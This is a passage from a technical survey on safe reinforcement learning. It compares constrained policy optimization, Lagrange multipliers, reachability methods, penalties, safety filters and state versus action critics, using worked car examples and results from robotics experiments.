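For the careless driver at (1, 1), $\delta$ is −1/3 for braking and coasting and +2/3 for accelerating. These values match the cost advantages given earlier, and computing them this way requires neither a model nor action values.

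Suppose a softmax turns one adjustable score per action into the driver's action probabilities. The derivative of the crash probability with respect to each score is that action's probability times its advantage, which gives −1/9, −1/9 and +2/9. One gradient descent step of size 1 lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.33 to 0.26, which also lowers the crash probability at (1, 1).

In practice $V_c$ is itself an estimate, and its errors bias $\delta$. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe generalized advantage estimation as the most common way to handle this. It adds up the errors along the rest of the trajectory:

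$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\eta)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1.$$

At $\eta=0$, the estimate relies entirely on $V_c$ at the next state. At $\eta=1$, the later values cancel, leaving the observed total cost minus $V_c(s_t)$. Suppose the driver very rarely coasts at (2, 1), so the advantage of coasting there is close to 1/3. If the learned value of (1, 1) is wrongly 0.1, $\eta=0$ gives 0.1 every time. With $\eta=1$, the estimate is about 1 on trips that crash and 0 on the others, which is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.47. Intermediate values of $\eta$ give less noise than $\eta=1$ but add some bias.

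Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses cost advantages to predict the cost of a new policy $\pi'$ before adopting it:

$$V_c^{\pi'}(\rho)\approx V_c^{\pi}(\rho)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states that the old policy visits. The prediction is good only if the two policies are similar, so CPO keeps each update small. Among the small updates whose predicted cost is within the limit, it looks for the one with the most reward. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that early in training there may be no such update. CPO then reduces cost alone, and learning the task has to wait.

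A common alternative is to add a cost weight $\lambda$ to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm that also keeps its updates small. The policy is then updated using the combined advantage $A_r-\lambda A_c$. Suppose accelerating at (1, 1) has a reward advantage of +0.4 and the other two actions each have −0.2. At $\lambda=0.6$ the combined advantages are all zero. The update makes accelerating more likely if the weight is lower than this and less likely if it is higher.

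### Gradients through an action value

Off-policy methods keep old transitions in a buffer and reuse them many times. They usually train two networks together, a critic that estimates $Q$ and an actor that outputs actions. For an actor with parameters $\theta$ that outputs a single action $a=\pi_\theta(s)$, the gradient of the expected cost is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

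The slope of an action-value critic with respect to the action shows which small change in the action would lower the cost. A state value does not take the action as an input, so computing this slope from it requires a model of the environment.

The method therefore depends on the critic's slope as well as its values. Suppose the pedal can change the car's speed by any amount $a$ between −1 and 1. From (1, 1) the car moves to position $-a$, and if the safest driver then takes over, it gets no closer to the wall. The worst-margin value is $Q_g=-a$, so its slope is −1 everywhere and always pushes the actor toward easing off. The failure probability is 0 for $a\le 0$ and 1 for $a>0$, so its slope is zero on both sides of the jump. An actor that outputs $a=0.5$ would crash the car, but an exact failure critic would not show it which way to change $a$. Neural networks and random actions smooth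 out the jump, so such critics can still work, but the gradient then depends on the smoothing. The on-policy update avoids this problem because it never differentiates the cost with respect to the action.

Small errors in a critic can also produce large errors in its slope. If the true worst margin is $-a$ and the critic learns $-a+0.02\sin(100a)$, its value is never off by more than 0.02, but its slope ranges from −3 to +1. At pedal positions where the slope is positive, following the gradient makes the actor accelerate.

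Off-policy methods reuse each transition, so they usually need less data than on-policy methods, but they depend more on the critic. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car on two tasks and found that CPO, an on-policy method, took far more steps to converge than methods based on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. This result fits the usual pattern, although the algorithms differ in more than data reuse.

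### One multiplier for the whole task

The weight $\lambda$ is known as a Lagrange multiplier. The usual way to find it is to raise it when the expected cost exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(V_c^\pi(\rho)-b)\big\}.$$

This update can make training oscillate. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the agent's best response is to always move when the weight is below 1, which violates the constraint by 0.5, and to always stay when the weight is above 1, which satisfies it with 0.25 to spare. The weight rises by $0.5\alpha$ after each round of moving and falls by $0.25\alpha$ after each round of staying, so the agent moves in a third of the rounds. This fraction matches the best policy's probability of moving, but the agent doesn't follow that policy in any single round.

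A single multiplier also responds only to the average cost. In the earlier example, where the limit is 0.05 and one trip in ten starts at (1, 1), the driver can learn to accelerate there half the time before the multiplier rises.

### A multiplier for each state

If the limit applies to every state, each state needs its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$. With many states, a neural network has to represent this function.

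Yu and colleagues combine such multipliers with worst-margin values. Their method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_r(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,Q_g(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

while each multiplier changes in the opposite direction to the margin:

$$\lambda(s)\leftarrow\lambda(s)-\alpha\,Q_g(s,\pi(s)),$$

kept between 0 and a large cap. The cap is there for doomed states. At (0, 2) the worst margin is negative whatever the driver does, so the multiplier would otherwise grow forever. Near the cap the reward hardly counts, and the policy simply takes the safest action.

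Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. If the starting states include the whole maximal safe set, any policy that meets the constraints keeps the agent safe when it starts from any state in that set.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that went above and below the permitted range of heights. The method learned a policy that followed the circle wherever the limits allowed, with no violations. A version of SAC with a hand-designed barrier also had no violations, but it only flew horizontally. But the method caused more violations early in training, because it explores up to the boundary of the safe set.

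A network that outputs a multiplier for each state can be harder to train than a single multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. And when the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network can lose the penalty it learned there.

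Their method uses the cost value. Let $F(s)=V_c^\pi(s)-b$ be the excess over the limit in state $s$, and let $\mu$ be a penalty strength. Each state gets the weight

$$w(s)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\mu F(s)\},$$

and the policy minimizes $-V_r^\pi(\rho)+\frac{1}{2\mu}\mathbb{E}[w(s)^2]$. The multiplier network then learns to output $w(s)$ by ordinary regression. With $b=0.1$, $\mu=5$ and a multiplier that starts at 0, the careless driver's value of 1/3 at (1, 1) gives a weight of 1.17 at once. An ordinary multiplier with a step size of 0.01 would have reached only 0.002 after one update. The regression also gives the network a definite target in every sampled state, including those where the multiplier should stay as it is.

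Zhang and colleagues set the limit to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. With a limit of 0, the excess could never be negative, so the target could never be lower than the current multiplier. An early overestimate of the cost would then leave a lasting penalty.

They prove that the multipliers converge and that every limit of the policies is optimal, but only if the reward is a concave function of the policy and the cost value is a convex one. The convexity condition can fail even in the car example. Suppose a driver coasts at (2, 1) with probability $p$ and then accelerates at (1, 1) with probability $q$, and brakes otherwise. The crash probability is $pq$. It is 0 at $p=1$, $q=0$ and at $p=0$, $q=1$, but 1/4 halfway between them, so it is not convex. The proof also assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum and that the network represents the multipliers exactly.

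The experimental support is better. On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, the method had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the algorithms tested. Replacing the regression with ordinary gradient updates made training less stable and the results worse.

This method also uses $Q$ in the policy update. To get the cost value of a state, Zhang and colleagues average the action values of five actions drawn from the policy. The multipliers depend only on the state, so one can plot them as a map. The region of high multipliers around obstacles expanded as the robot's speed increased, as expected, since braking distance grows with speed. A multiplier can be zero beside a hazard if approaching the hazard would not increase reward, so it does not measure risk.

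### Different goals inside and outside the safe region

Feasible Policy Iteration does without multipliers. It first finds the region $S^\pi$ in which the current policy stays safe forever. For this it can use $F^\pi(s)=\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, with a value of 0 if there is none. It then updates the policy differently on each side of the boundary:

$$\pi'(s)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{a:\,f(s,a)\in S^\pi}\;r(s,a)+\gamma V_r^\pi(f(s,a)) & s\in S^\pi\\[4pt] \arg\min_a\,F^\pi(f(s,a)) & s\notin S^\pi.\end{cases}$$

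A driver who always coasts is safe only at a standstill. In the first round, the driver learns to brake whenever the car is moving, because braking either stops the car or delays the crash the longest. The driver is still not allowed to accelerate from a standstill, because the coasting policy is unsafe in every moving state. But the new policy is safe throughout the maximal safe set, so in the second round the driver can accelerate from a standstill whenever that earns more reward.

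The paper proves that the safe region never shrinks and that the reward value inside the old region never decreases. The largest error in $F$ shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. These guarantees cover finite problems with definite outcomes and exact values.

The update as written requires the dynamics $f$. The practical version replaces $F(f(s,a))$ with a learned action value $G(s,a)$ and treats an action as safe if $G$ is below 0.1, which at $\gamma=0.99$ means any violation must be at least 230 steps away. Inside the region, the policy loss includes a term that grows without bound as $G$ approaches 0.1, which keeps the policy away from the threshold.

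On four control tasks, this version never violated the constraints when started from a grid of states where safety was possible. Every comparison method violated them on at least one task, and CPO failed in every episode of a lane-keeping task. In four grid worlds, a version with tables of action values also learned faster than one with a multiplier. The version with tables could discard an action as soon as the cost table showed it was unsafe, whereas a multiplier first has to grow until the cost outweighs the reward.

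### When a large penalty is enough

If the agent must never fail, a fixed penalty for failure can replace the separate safety value. *Safe Value Functions* proves this for deterministic systems, provided that a system that can no longer avoid failure must fail within some maximum time $T$. For any penalty above some finite threshold, every policy that is optimal for the penalized reward stays safe when starting from any state in the maximal safe set, and earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

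A penalty can enforce a zero limit because the limit only removes actions. Inside the maximal safe set, the constrained problem is an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions, and a large penalty makes those actions worse than any safe one. A penalty may not be enough when the limit allows some risk, as Szepesvári's example showed.

How large the penalty must be depends on the rewards, the discount factor and $T$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some safe states offer no reward at all. The paper's formula then gives a sufficient penalty of

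$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left(\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

| Longest delay before failure, $T$ | $p^*$ at $\gamma=0.9$ | $p^*$ at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 steps | 82 | 24 |
| 50 steps | about 2,150 | 68 |

A short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty if failure can be far in the future. Applying the penalty as early as possible helps, for example when a robot falls off a shelf rather than when it hits the floor.

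The penalty needed depends just as much on the design of the reward. In a simulation where a satellite had to stay within a range of distances, any positive penalty was sufficient when the reward was given only at the target position and speed. When the reward depended only on being near the target position, it also rewarded the satellite for passing through states from which it could no longer avoid leaving that range, and the necessary penalty rose to 111.

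If a value function meets the paper's conditions, there is a gap between the values of safe states and those of doomed states, so a threshold can recover the maximal safe set. This may fail when a neural network approximates the value function, because a very low value in a doomed state can also lower the estimates for nearby safe states. The paper leaves open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

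### Entropy keeps options open

A policy that is optimal under a large penalty may still move right along the edge of the safe set, where one mistake leads to failure. Massiani and colleagues found that the entropy bonus, a standard part of algorithms such as SAC, counteracts this. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

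A safe policy gives probability only to safe actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. For the car, this limit is $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ at (1, 0), $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 2), where only braking is safe. An agent rewarded for future entropy therefore has an incentive to avoid (1, 2), even though the state is safe.

The bonus also works against the penalty, because it gives every action some probability, even fatal ones. In the optimal policy, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their values and $\alpha$ is the temperature. Making a fatal action a thousand times less likely than a safe one requires a difference of 6.9 at $\alpha=1$ and 69 at $\alpha=10$. The penalty must therefore grow with the temperature, and no finite penalty makes the stochastic policy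 perfectly safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe in every state of the maximal safe set, so in deployment they always take that action.

Agents were trained without disturbances, then tested with random noise added to their actions. In one task, the reward encouraged a pendulum to lean further than its motor could safely hold it. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright and withstood more noise. A hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some agents stood still. The link between entropy and robustness to noise has been observed in experiments but not yet proved.

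### Training inside a safety filter

Penalties and multipliers make a policy safe only once it has learned enough, whereas a filter that is active during training can prevent failures from the start. Oh and colleagues prove that the right kind of filter does not limit what the policy can learn in the long run, although many researchers have suspected that filtering does.

They treat the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes $a$ and the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$, the policy receives the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$ and moves to the next state that $\phi(s,a)$ produces. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

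- Every episode starts in the maximal safe set.
- The dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter never executes an action that could lead out of the maximal safe set.
- It leaves every other action unchanged.

The agent is then safe throughout training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter. If the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

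The filter doesn't change a safe policy's actions, so the policy earns the same reward with or without it. Any policy combined with the filter is also a safe policy. The best reward a safe policy can earn is therefore the same as the best reward any policy can earn with the filter.

The last assumption in the list excludes many practical filters, such as the Q-CBF filter that kept the car from parking right at the wall.

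Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on their driving tasks. One checked a learned safety value, and the other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy to see whether the car could stop safely. The simulating filter prevented every violation in five training runs per task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in its network, though fewer than occurred with CPO or with SAC alone. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. However, the simulating filter's result depends on a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly, and the violation counts don't include the earlier training of the filters.

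### Many proposals, one executed action

The theorem compares optimal policies, but a filter can still make an optimal policy harder to find. Markgraf and colleagues study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many proposed actions then become the same executed action, an effect they call action aliasing. With the continuous pedal at (1, 1), the closest safe action to any positive $a$ is 0. Proposals of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore have identical results, and the policy cannot learn from the reward that 0.1 is closer to being safe.

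The effect depends on where the filter sits in the learning algorithm. If it is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals, and this value is flat for all positive $a$. If it is part of the policy, the gradient has to pass through the filter:

$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a\phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{u}Q(s,u)\big|_{u=\phi(s,a)}.$$

For positive $a$, the middle factor is zero. When actions have several dimensions, the gradient loses only its component perpendicular to the boundary of the set of safe actions.

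Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, a learned critic can still provide some gradient because it is rarely perfectly flat. A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty such as $w\,(a-\phi(s,a))^2$ from the reward. The penalty is $0.81w$ for proposing 0.9 but only $0.01w$ for proposing 0.1, which pushes the policy back toward safety. With a suitable remedy of this kind, putting the filter in the policy performed at least as well as putting it in the environment.

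The reward critic has to learn from the proposed action if the filter is part of the environment, since that is the action the policy controls, but it should learn from the executed action if the filter is part of the policy.

A safety critic that evaluates actions before the filter changes them must learn from the executed action. Suppose the driver proposes accelerating at (1, 1), but the filter brakes and the car stops at (1, 0). If the training data record this as the result of accelerating, the critic learns a worst margin of 1 for an action whose true margin is −1. The filter would then start to allow that action. Recording both the proposed and the executed action at every step avoids this.

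### Learning about danger without causing it

If a filter always stops the driver from accelerating at (1, 1), the new data contain no example of what accelerating does there. This makes the critic behind the filter harder to train, because a safety critic usually needs such examples to learn where the boundary lies. The examples can come from a simulator, past accidents or failures during training. A critic can also assign high risk to unfamiliar actions, as in Conservative Safety Critics, but it then rejects harmless actions that haven't been tried.

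*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead avoids unsafe exploration. The support of a policy is the set of actions it takes with positive probability. If all of these actions are safe, data collected with the policy contain no failures. The policy doesn't have to be good at the task, because Q-learning can find a better policy from the same data. But the method requires a safe policy before training starts, such as a trusted controller, and that policy has to try enough different actions to include the useful ones.

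The learner also has to stay close to the actions in the data, for example by using an expectile as FISOR does, because the values of other actions are only extrapolations. The resulting policy can be safe without a safety critic, but it is impossible to tell from the data which of the missing actions are dangerous and which the controller just never tried.

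## Errors in the model and errors in the critic

A filter has to act on learned safety values that contain errors. A filter that uses $V$ can mispredict the next state or misestimate that state's value, while one that uses $Q$ can misestimate how safety changes with the action.

### A bound for each form

Suppose each action has one definite outcome. Let $\hat f$ be the model of the dynamics, and let $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ be learned estimates of the best achievable worst margins. Let $\varepsilon_f$ be the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one, and let $\varepsilon_V$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ be the largest errors of the two critics. The Lipschitz constant $L_V$ is the steepest slope of the true $V$, so two states a distance $x$ apart have values that differ by at most $L_V x$. The error of a filter that uses $V$ then has two parts:

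$$|\hat V(\hat f(s,a))-V(f(s,a))|\le\underbrace{|\hat V(\hat f(s,a))-V(\hat f(s,a))|}_{\le\,\varepsilon_V}+\underbrace{|V(\hat f(s,a))-V(f(s,a))|}_{\le\,L_V\varepsilon_f}.$$

A filter that uses $V$ at a predicted state has an error of at most $\varepsilon_V+L_V\varepsilon_f$. The first term is the critic's error at that state, and the second comes from evaluating the critic at the wrong state. A filter that uses $Q$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon_Q$. To ensure that every accepted action is safe, each filter needs a threshold equal to its error bound instead of 0. Li and colleagues prove this for $Q$, although they kept a threshold of zero in their experiments. With that threshold, the $Q$ filter can wrongly accept an action only if the action's true value is between $-\varepsilon_Q$ and 0.

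The bound for $V$ is tighter when $\varepsilon_V+L_V\varepsilon_f<\varepsilon_Q$. In the continuous-time version of the car, the worst margin is $d-v^2/2$, and its slope is at most $\sqrt 5\approx 2.24$ at speeds up to 2. If the model is accurate to 0.05 and the state critic to 0.1, the total error is at most about 0.21. An action critic has to be accurate to about 0.21 everywhere to match this bound.

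The comparison is simpler if both filters start from the same state critic. Suppose an engineer lifts $\hat V$ through recorded transitions to make labels for $\hat Q$. The labels are then within $\varepsilon_V$ of the truth, because taking a minimum with the present margin cannot enlarge an error. If the network fits the labels to within $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$, the error of $\hat Q$ is at most $\varepsilon_V+\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$. The state critic's error now appears in both bounds, so $V$ has the tighter one exactly when

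$$L_V\varepsilon_f<\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}.$$

An accurate simulator favors $V$. Friction that the model leaves out favors $Q$, because the recorded transitions include its effects.

If an engineer computes $V$ with the same model that the filter uses for lookahead, an error in that model affects both $V$ and the lookahead. In the earlier example of a car whose brakes had lost half their strength, the old map gave a value of 1 to a state whose true value was −1, so $\varepsilon_V$ was at least 2 before the filter had predicted anything.

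### How steep the safety value is

Model errors matter more where $V$ is steep. The failure probability can jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the safe set, so it may have no finite Lipschitz constant, and a tiny error in the predicted state can then reverse the verdict on an action. The worst margin usually changes more gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, bound its slope in the discounted form:

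$$L_V\le L_g\,\max\Big\{1,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}\qquad\text{if }\gamma L_f<1.$$

Here $L_g$ is the steepest slope of the safety margin, and $L_f$ is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If $L_f$ is at most 1, the value is no steeper than the margin. For the braking car, $L_f$ is about 1.6, because a difference in speed also creates a difference in position. The theorem therefore applies only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, which is far too low to give a useful safety value. The car's value may still have a moderate slope at higher $\gamma$, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

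The designer has some control over $L_g$. When people can only label camera images as "failed" or "not failed", the obvious margin is a classifier's output, which jumps at the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty on the classifier's slope. In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with no loss of accuracy.

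The next experiment used a real robot arm, which had to lift an open bag of candy without spilling it. A barrier filter with the steep margin prevented every spill, but the robot completed only 38% of the lifts. With the smooth margin it completed 80%, again without spills. Both filters used an action critic, so a smooth margin also helps without a model. A steep margin gives nearly the same score to all actions until the robot is about to fail, so the filter can't use the scores to find a small correction that would help.

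A more accurate model can also be too slow to use. In the same study, a filter that predicted the next state with a large neural network took 115 milliseconds to check 30 actions and ran out of memory when checking 50. The action critic scored 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds.

### Critics that barely respond to the action

A critic can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing an action. If all actions are about equally safe in most recorded states, a critic whose output doesn't depend on the action will have a small average error, but it will give braking and accelerating the same value at (1, 1).

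This problem can arise when the fallback policy collects all the training data, because the critic is then trained on few of the actions that a task policy would propose. Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of their training data from the task policy. In a test with a deliberately unsafe lifting motion, a version trained without this mixture allowed erratic movements and spilled candy in 20% of trials.

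Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured the problem directly in vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision in a simulated task, the policy proposed 16 short sequences of movements, and the simulator determined which would break a safety rule, such as pushing the wrong object. Bolla then trained six critics to predict these results, five with access to the proposed movements and one with access only to the state.

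A critic's score was the probability that it gave a random unsafe case a higher risk than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Across all decisions, the critic given only the state scored 0.864, and the other five scored between 0.778 and 0.864. Among the 16 proposals at a single decision, those five scored only 0.551 to 0.560. They could recognize dangerous situations but could hardly tell a safe movement from an unsafe one in the same situation.

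Learning a model did not solve the problem. A network that predicted object positions scored 0.571 at ranking proposals, and a model based on image features scored slightly below chance. The critics may have had too few useful examples, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe proposals, and all of them came from one policy.

Simulating the policy's 16 proposals with an exact model, and trying two short fallback motions when all of them were unsafe, raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% for one policy on a set of ten long tasks. The fallback motions accounted for much of the gain. Trying them whenever the policy's first proposal was unsafe, without ranking the others, came within 3.5 percentage points of the full method on those tasks.

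Bolla also added errors to the simulator's starting object positions. On one set of tasks, a typical error of 2.35 millimeters only slightly reduced the detection of unsafe proposals, to 0.95. But the share of decisions where the filter picked a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%, with 28% expected by chance. Errors in the physics can be worse than errors in position. On the long tasks, changing the friction by 10% reduced correct choices to between 64% and 69%, compared with 82% for a position error of 9.4 millimeters.

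It makes sense for the bound above to use the largest error. A camera-based estimator with a median error of 0.56 millimeters reduced the safety gain more than artificial errors with about the same median, because its estimates were occasionally far off.

### One safety layer built in both forms

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. It builds the same kind of safety layer for a simulated four-legged robot twice, once with a state critic and once with a state-action critic. Both critics predict whether the robot will avoid falling for the next $H$ steps. Each is an ensemble of five networks, and the layer relies on the more pessimistic predictions.

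Let $h(s)$ be the state critic's score and $c$ the lowest acceptable score. The first version predicts the next state with a simulator $\hat f$ and requires

$$h(\hat f(s_t,a))\ge h(s_t)-\eta\,[h(s_t)-c].$$

With $\eta=0.5$ and $c=0.5$, the values that Ju and colleagues list, the part of the score above 0.5 may shrink by at most half in one step. The second version uses a critic $q(s,a)$ that estimates the score of the state *after* the action:

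$$q(s_t,a)\ge q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})-\eta\,[q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})-c].$$

The score of the previous action takes the place of the present state's score, so this version needs no simulator when the robot runs.

Solving either condition exactly would take a search over actions. The layer instead treats the predicted score as a linear function of the action near the proposal $a_0$. If $p$ is the predicted score for the proposal, $m$ is the score required and $k$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to the action, the corrected action is

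$$a^*=a_0+\frac{\max\{m-p,0\}}{\|k\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,k.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the disagreement within the ensemble, and $\lambda$ is a constant set to 1,000. Greater disagreement, which indicates that the critics' estimates are less certain, makes the layer's correction smaller. The effect is negligible unless the slope is close to zero, where it prevents very large corrections.

Suppose a robot has two motors and a present score of 0.9. The required score is $0.9-0.5\times0.4=0.7$. If the proposal has a predicted score of 0.6 and the slope is $(0.3,0.4)$, then $\|k\|^2=0.25$, and the correction without disagreement is

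$$\frac{0.1}{0.25}\,(0.3,\,0.4)=(0.12,\,0.16).$$

This raises the score by $0.3\times0.12+0.4\times0.16=0.1$, as required. But if the predicted slope has the wrong sign for the second motor, $(0.3,-0.4)$, the correction becomes $(0.12,-0.16)$, which lowers the true score by 0.028. Such an error can come from either the simulator or the state critic in the first version, but only from the action critic in the second.

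#### The disturbance tests

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground. One test added large random errors to the policy's actions, and another suddenly changed the speeds and positions of the robot's body and joints, as a push would. The researchers varied how often these disturbances occurred.

The main tests used the state-action version. With it, the robot stayed upright more often than with either an ordinary PPO policy trained with varied physics or the same policy with a neural barrier function. The ordinary policy failed quickly even under infrequent action noise. The results show that the layer helps, but these tests didn't compare the two versions.

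Ju and colleagues also compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise. With one step, the layer often reacted too late. With 50, the critic was harder to train and too cautious, so the robot earned less reward and in some conditions fell more often. The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, which is not among the four tested, so it is unclear which horizon the main results used.

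An appendix compares the two forms, using five training runs for each. The state-action version did clearly better under pushes. Under action noise, it did slightly better when the noise was rare, but the state-only version did better when the noise was frequent.

The bounds suggest why. A push makes the simulator's prediction wrong, so $\varepsilon_f$ is large. In one run on uneven ground, the simulator predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the score of the state the robot reached stayed close to 1, and the layer made needless corrections. Action noise leaves the physics unchanged but produces actions that were rare in the action critic's training, so $\varepsilon_Q$ grows. Ju and colleagues likewise attribute the second result to the action critic's sensitivity to large, frequent changes in its input.

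Their preference for the state-action form is therefore well supported for a robot whose simulator doesn't match its surroundings. The result isn't general, because the state-only version used a fixed simulator that ignored the changes in physics used in training. With a model that adapted to those changes, the state-only version might have performed as well.

The two conditions also respond differently to a push. If a push lowers the present score from 0.9 to 0.6, the state-only version requires a next score of only 0.55, while the state-action version still requires 0.7 because it uses the score from before the push. This stricter requirement may explain some of the state-action version's advantage under pushes.

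### A critic that includes the disturbance

As mentioned earlier, the critic of Oh and colleagues can take the disturbance as an extra input. This allows a robust version of the Q-CBF, whose condition is

$$\min_w Q(s,a,w)\ge\beta(V(s)),$$

where $w$ is a disturbance of limited size. The disturbance can represent a push or an error in the simulator that produced the training data. Suppose the car at (1, 1) has a continuous pedal, and its speed may end up 0.2 higher than the pedal setting $a$ implies on this one step. The car then moves to position $-a-0.2$ at worst, so the driver has to ease off by at least 0.2 to avoid the wall. A critic that ignored the disturbance would accept $a=0$.

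The disturbance network described earlier estimates the worst $w$ at each step. Oh and colleagues first tested the method on a pendulum that must not tilt more than 60 degrees, where a fine grid computation gives the correct safe set. The learned set nearly matched it and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed barriers. For each of the three filters, they computed the worst disturbance separately and started 20 runs near the edge of its safe set, and none of the runs failed.

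The four-legged robot from the earlier comparison of filters was a harder test. It failed if any corner of its body came within 10 centimeters of the ground, and an adversary chose the direction of the pushes and where they struck the body. The safe rate was 100% with the Q-CBF, 38% with the least-restrictive filter and 16% with no filter. These rates compare filter designs rather than $V$ with $Q$, because the test did not include a barrier filter that used $V$ with an accurate simulator.

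The adversary was also the same network that the Q-CBF used to predict the worst push, so the filter was well prepared for it. Even against this adversary, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### A state-action filter against a model-based one

He and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated vehicle driving among four obstacles. For the state-action filter, they trained a barrier directly on a million random transitions. For the model-based filter, they fitted a neural network to the dynamics, used the network to compute which states were safe over 20 steps, and trained a state barrier on the results. Each filter then corrected the same four task controllers, starting from 141 states that both filters classified as safe. The table gives the share of runs that met every constraint.

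| Task controller | No filter | Model-based filter | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers toward the goal only | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Also steers away from obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Learned, no penalty for violations | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Learned, with a penalty | 82% | 89% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that errors in the model and in the state barrier added up, as the bound for $V$ would predict. The fitted model was quite accurate, with a mean squared error of about 0.0002, but the barrier's training labels came from 20-step predictions, in which small errors can accumulate.

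The comparison may also have favored the state-action filter. He and colleagues trained its barrier with stricter constraints than the real ones, to allow for learning errors, and they do not mention doing the same for the model-based filter. In their earlier pendulum study, such an allowance raised the share of safe runs from 70% to 100%, so it could explain much of the gap here.

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead at every moment. It was safe in every run when it planned 20 or 25 steps ahead, but each decision took an average of 33 or 81 milliseconds respectively, compared with less than 3 for the state-action filter. Planning 15 steps ahead took 17 milliseconds and was safe in 96% of runs. Model predictive control could therefore match the state-action filter on safety, but it needed much more computation.

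### Guarantees when the error has a known limit

A limit on the critic's error can restore a guarantee. He and colleagues start from a barrier function $h$ for which, in *every*, state, some action satisfies $h(f(s,a))\ge\rho h(s)$ with $0<\rho<1$. Outside the safe set, where $h$ is negative, this means that the system can move back toward safety. They lift $h$ to an action value as before and train a network $\hat Q$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$. Two changes then keep the system safe:

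1. Design $h$ for a stricter margin, $g(s)-D$, where $D=\dfrac{2\rho}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$.
2. Accept every action with $\hat Q(s,a)\ge-(D+\varepsilon)$.

It seems odd to loosen the threshold, but with a threshold of 0, a pessimistic error could leave the filter with no acceptable action. The stricter margin makes up for the looser threshold. The proof shows that if $h(s)\ge-D$ now, the same is true after the next step:

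- The best action has a true value of at least $h(s)\ge-D$. Its learned value is at least $-D-\varepsilon$, so the filter accepts it.
- Any accepted action has a true value of at least $-D-2\varepsilon$. The next state therefore has $h\ge-\rho(D+2\varepsilon)$, which equals $-D$.

Since $h$ never exceeds $g-D$, the real margin $g$ stays at or above zero.

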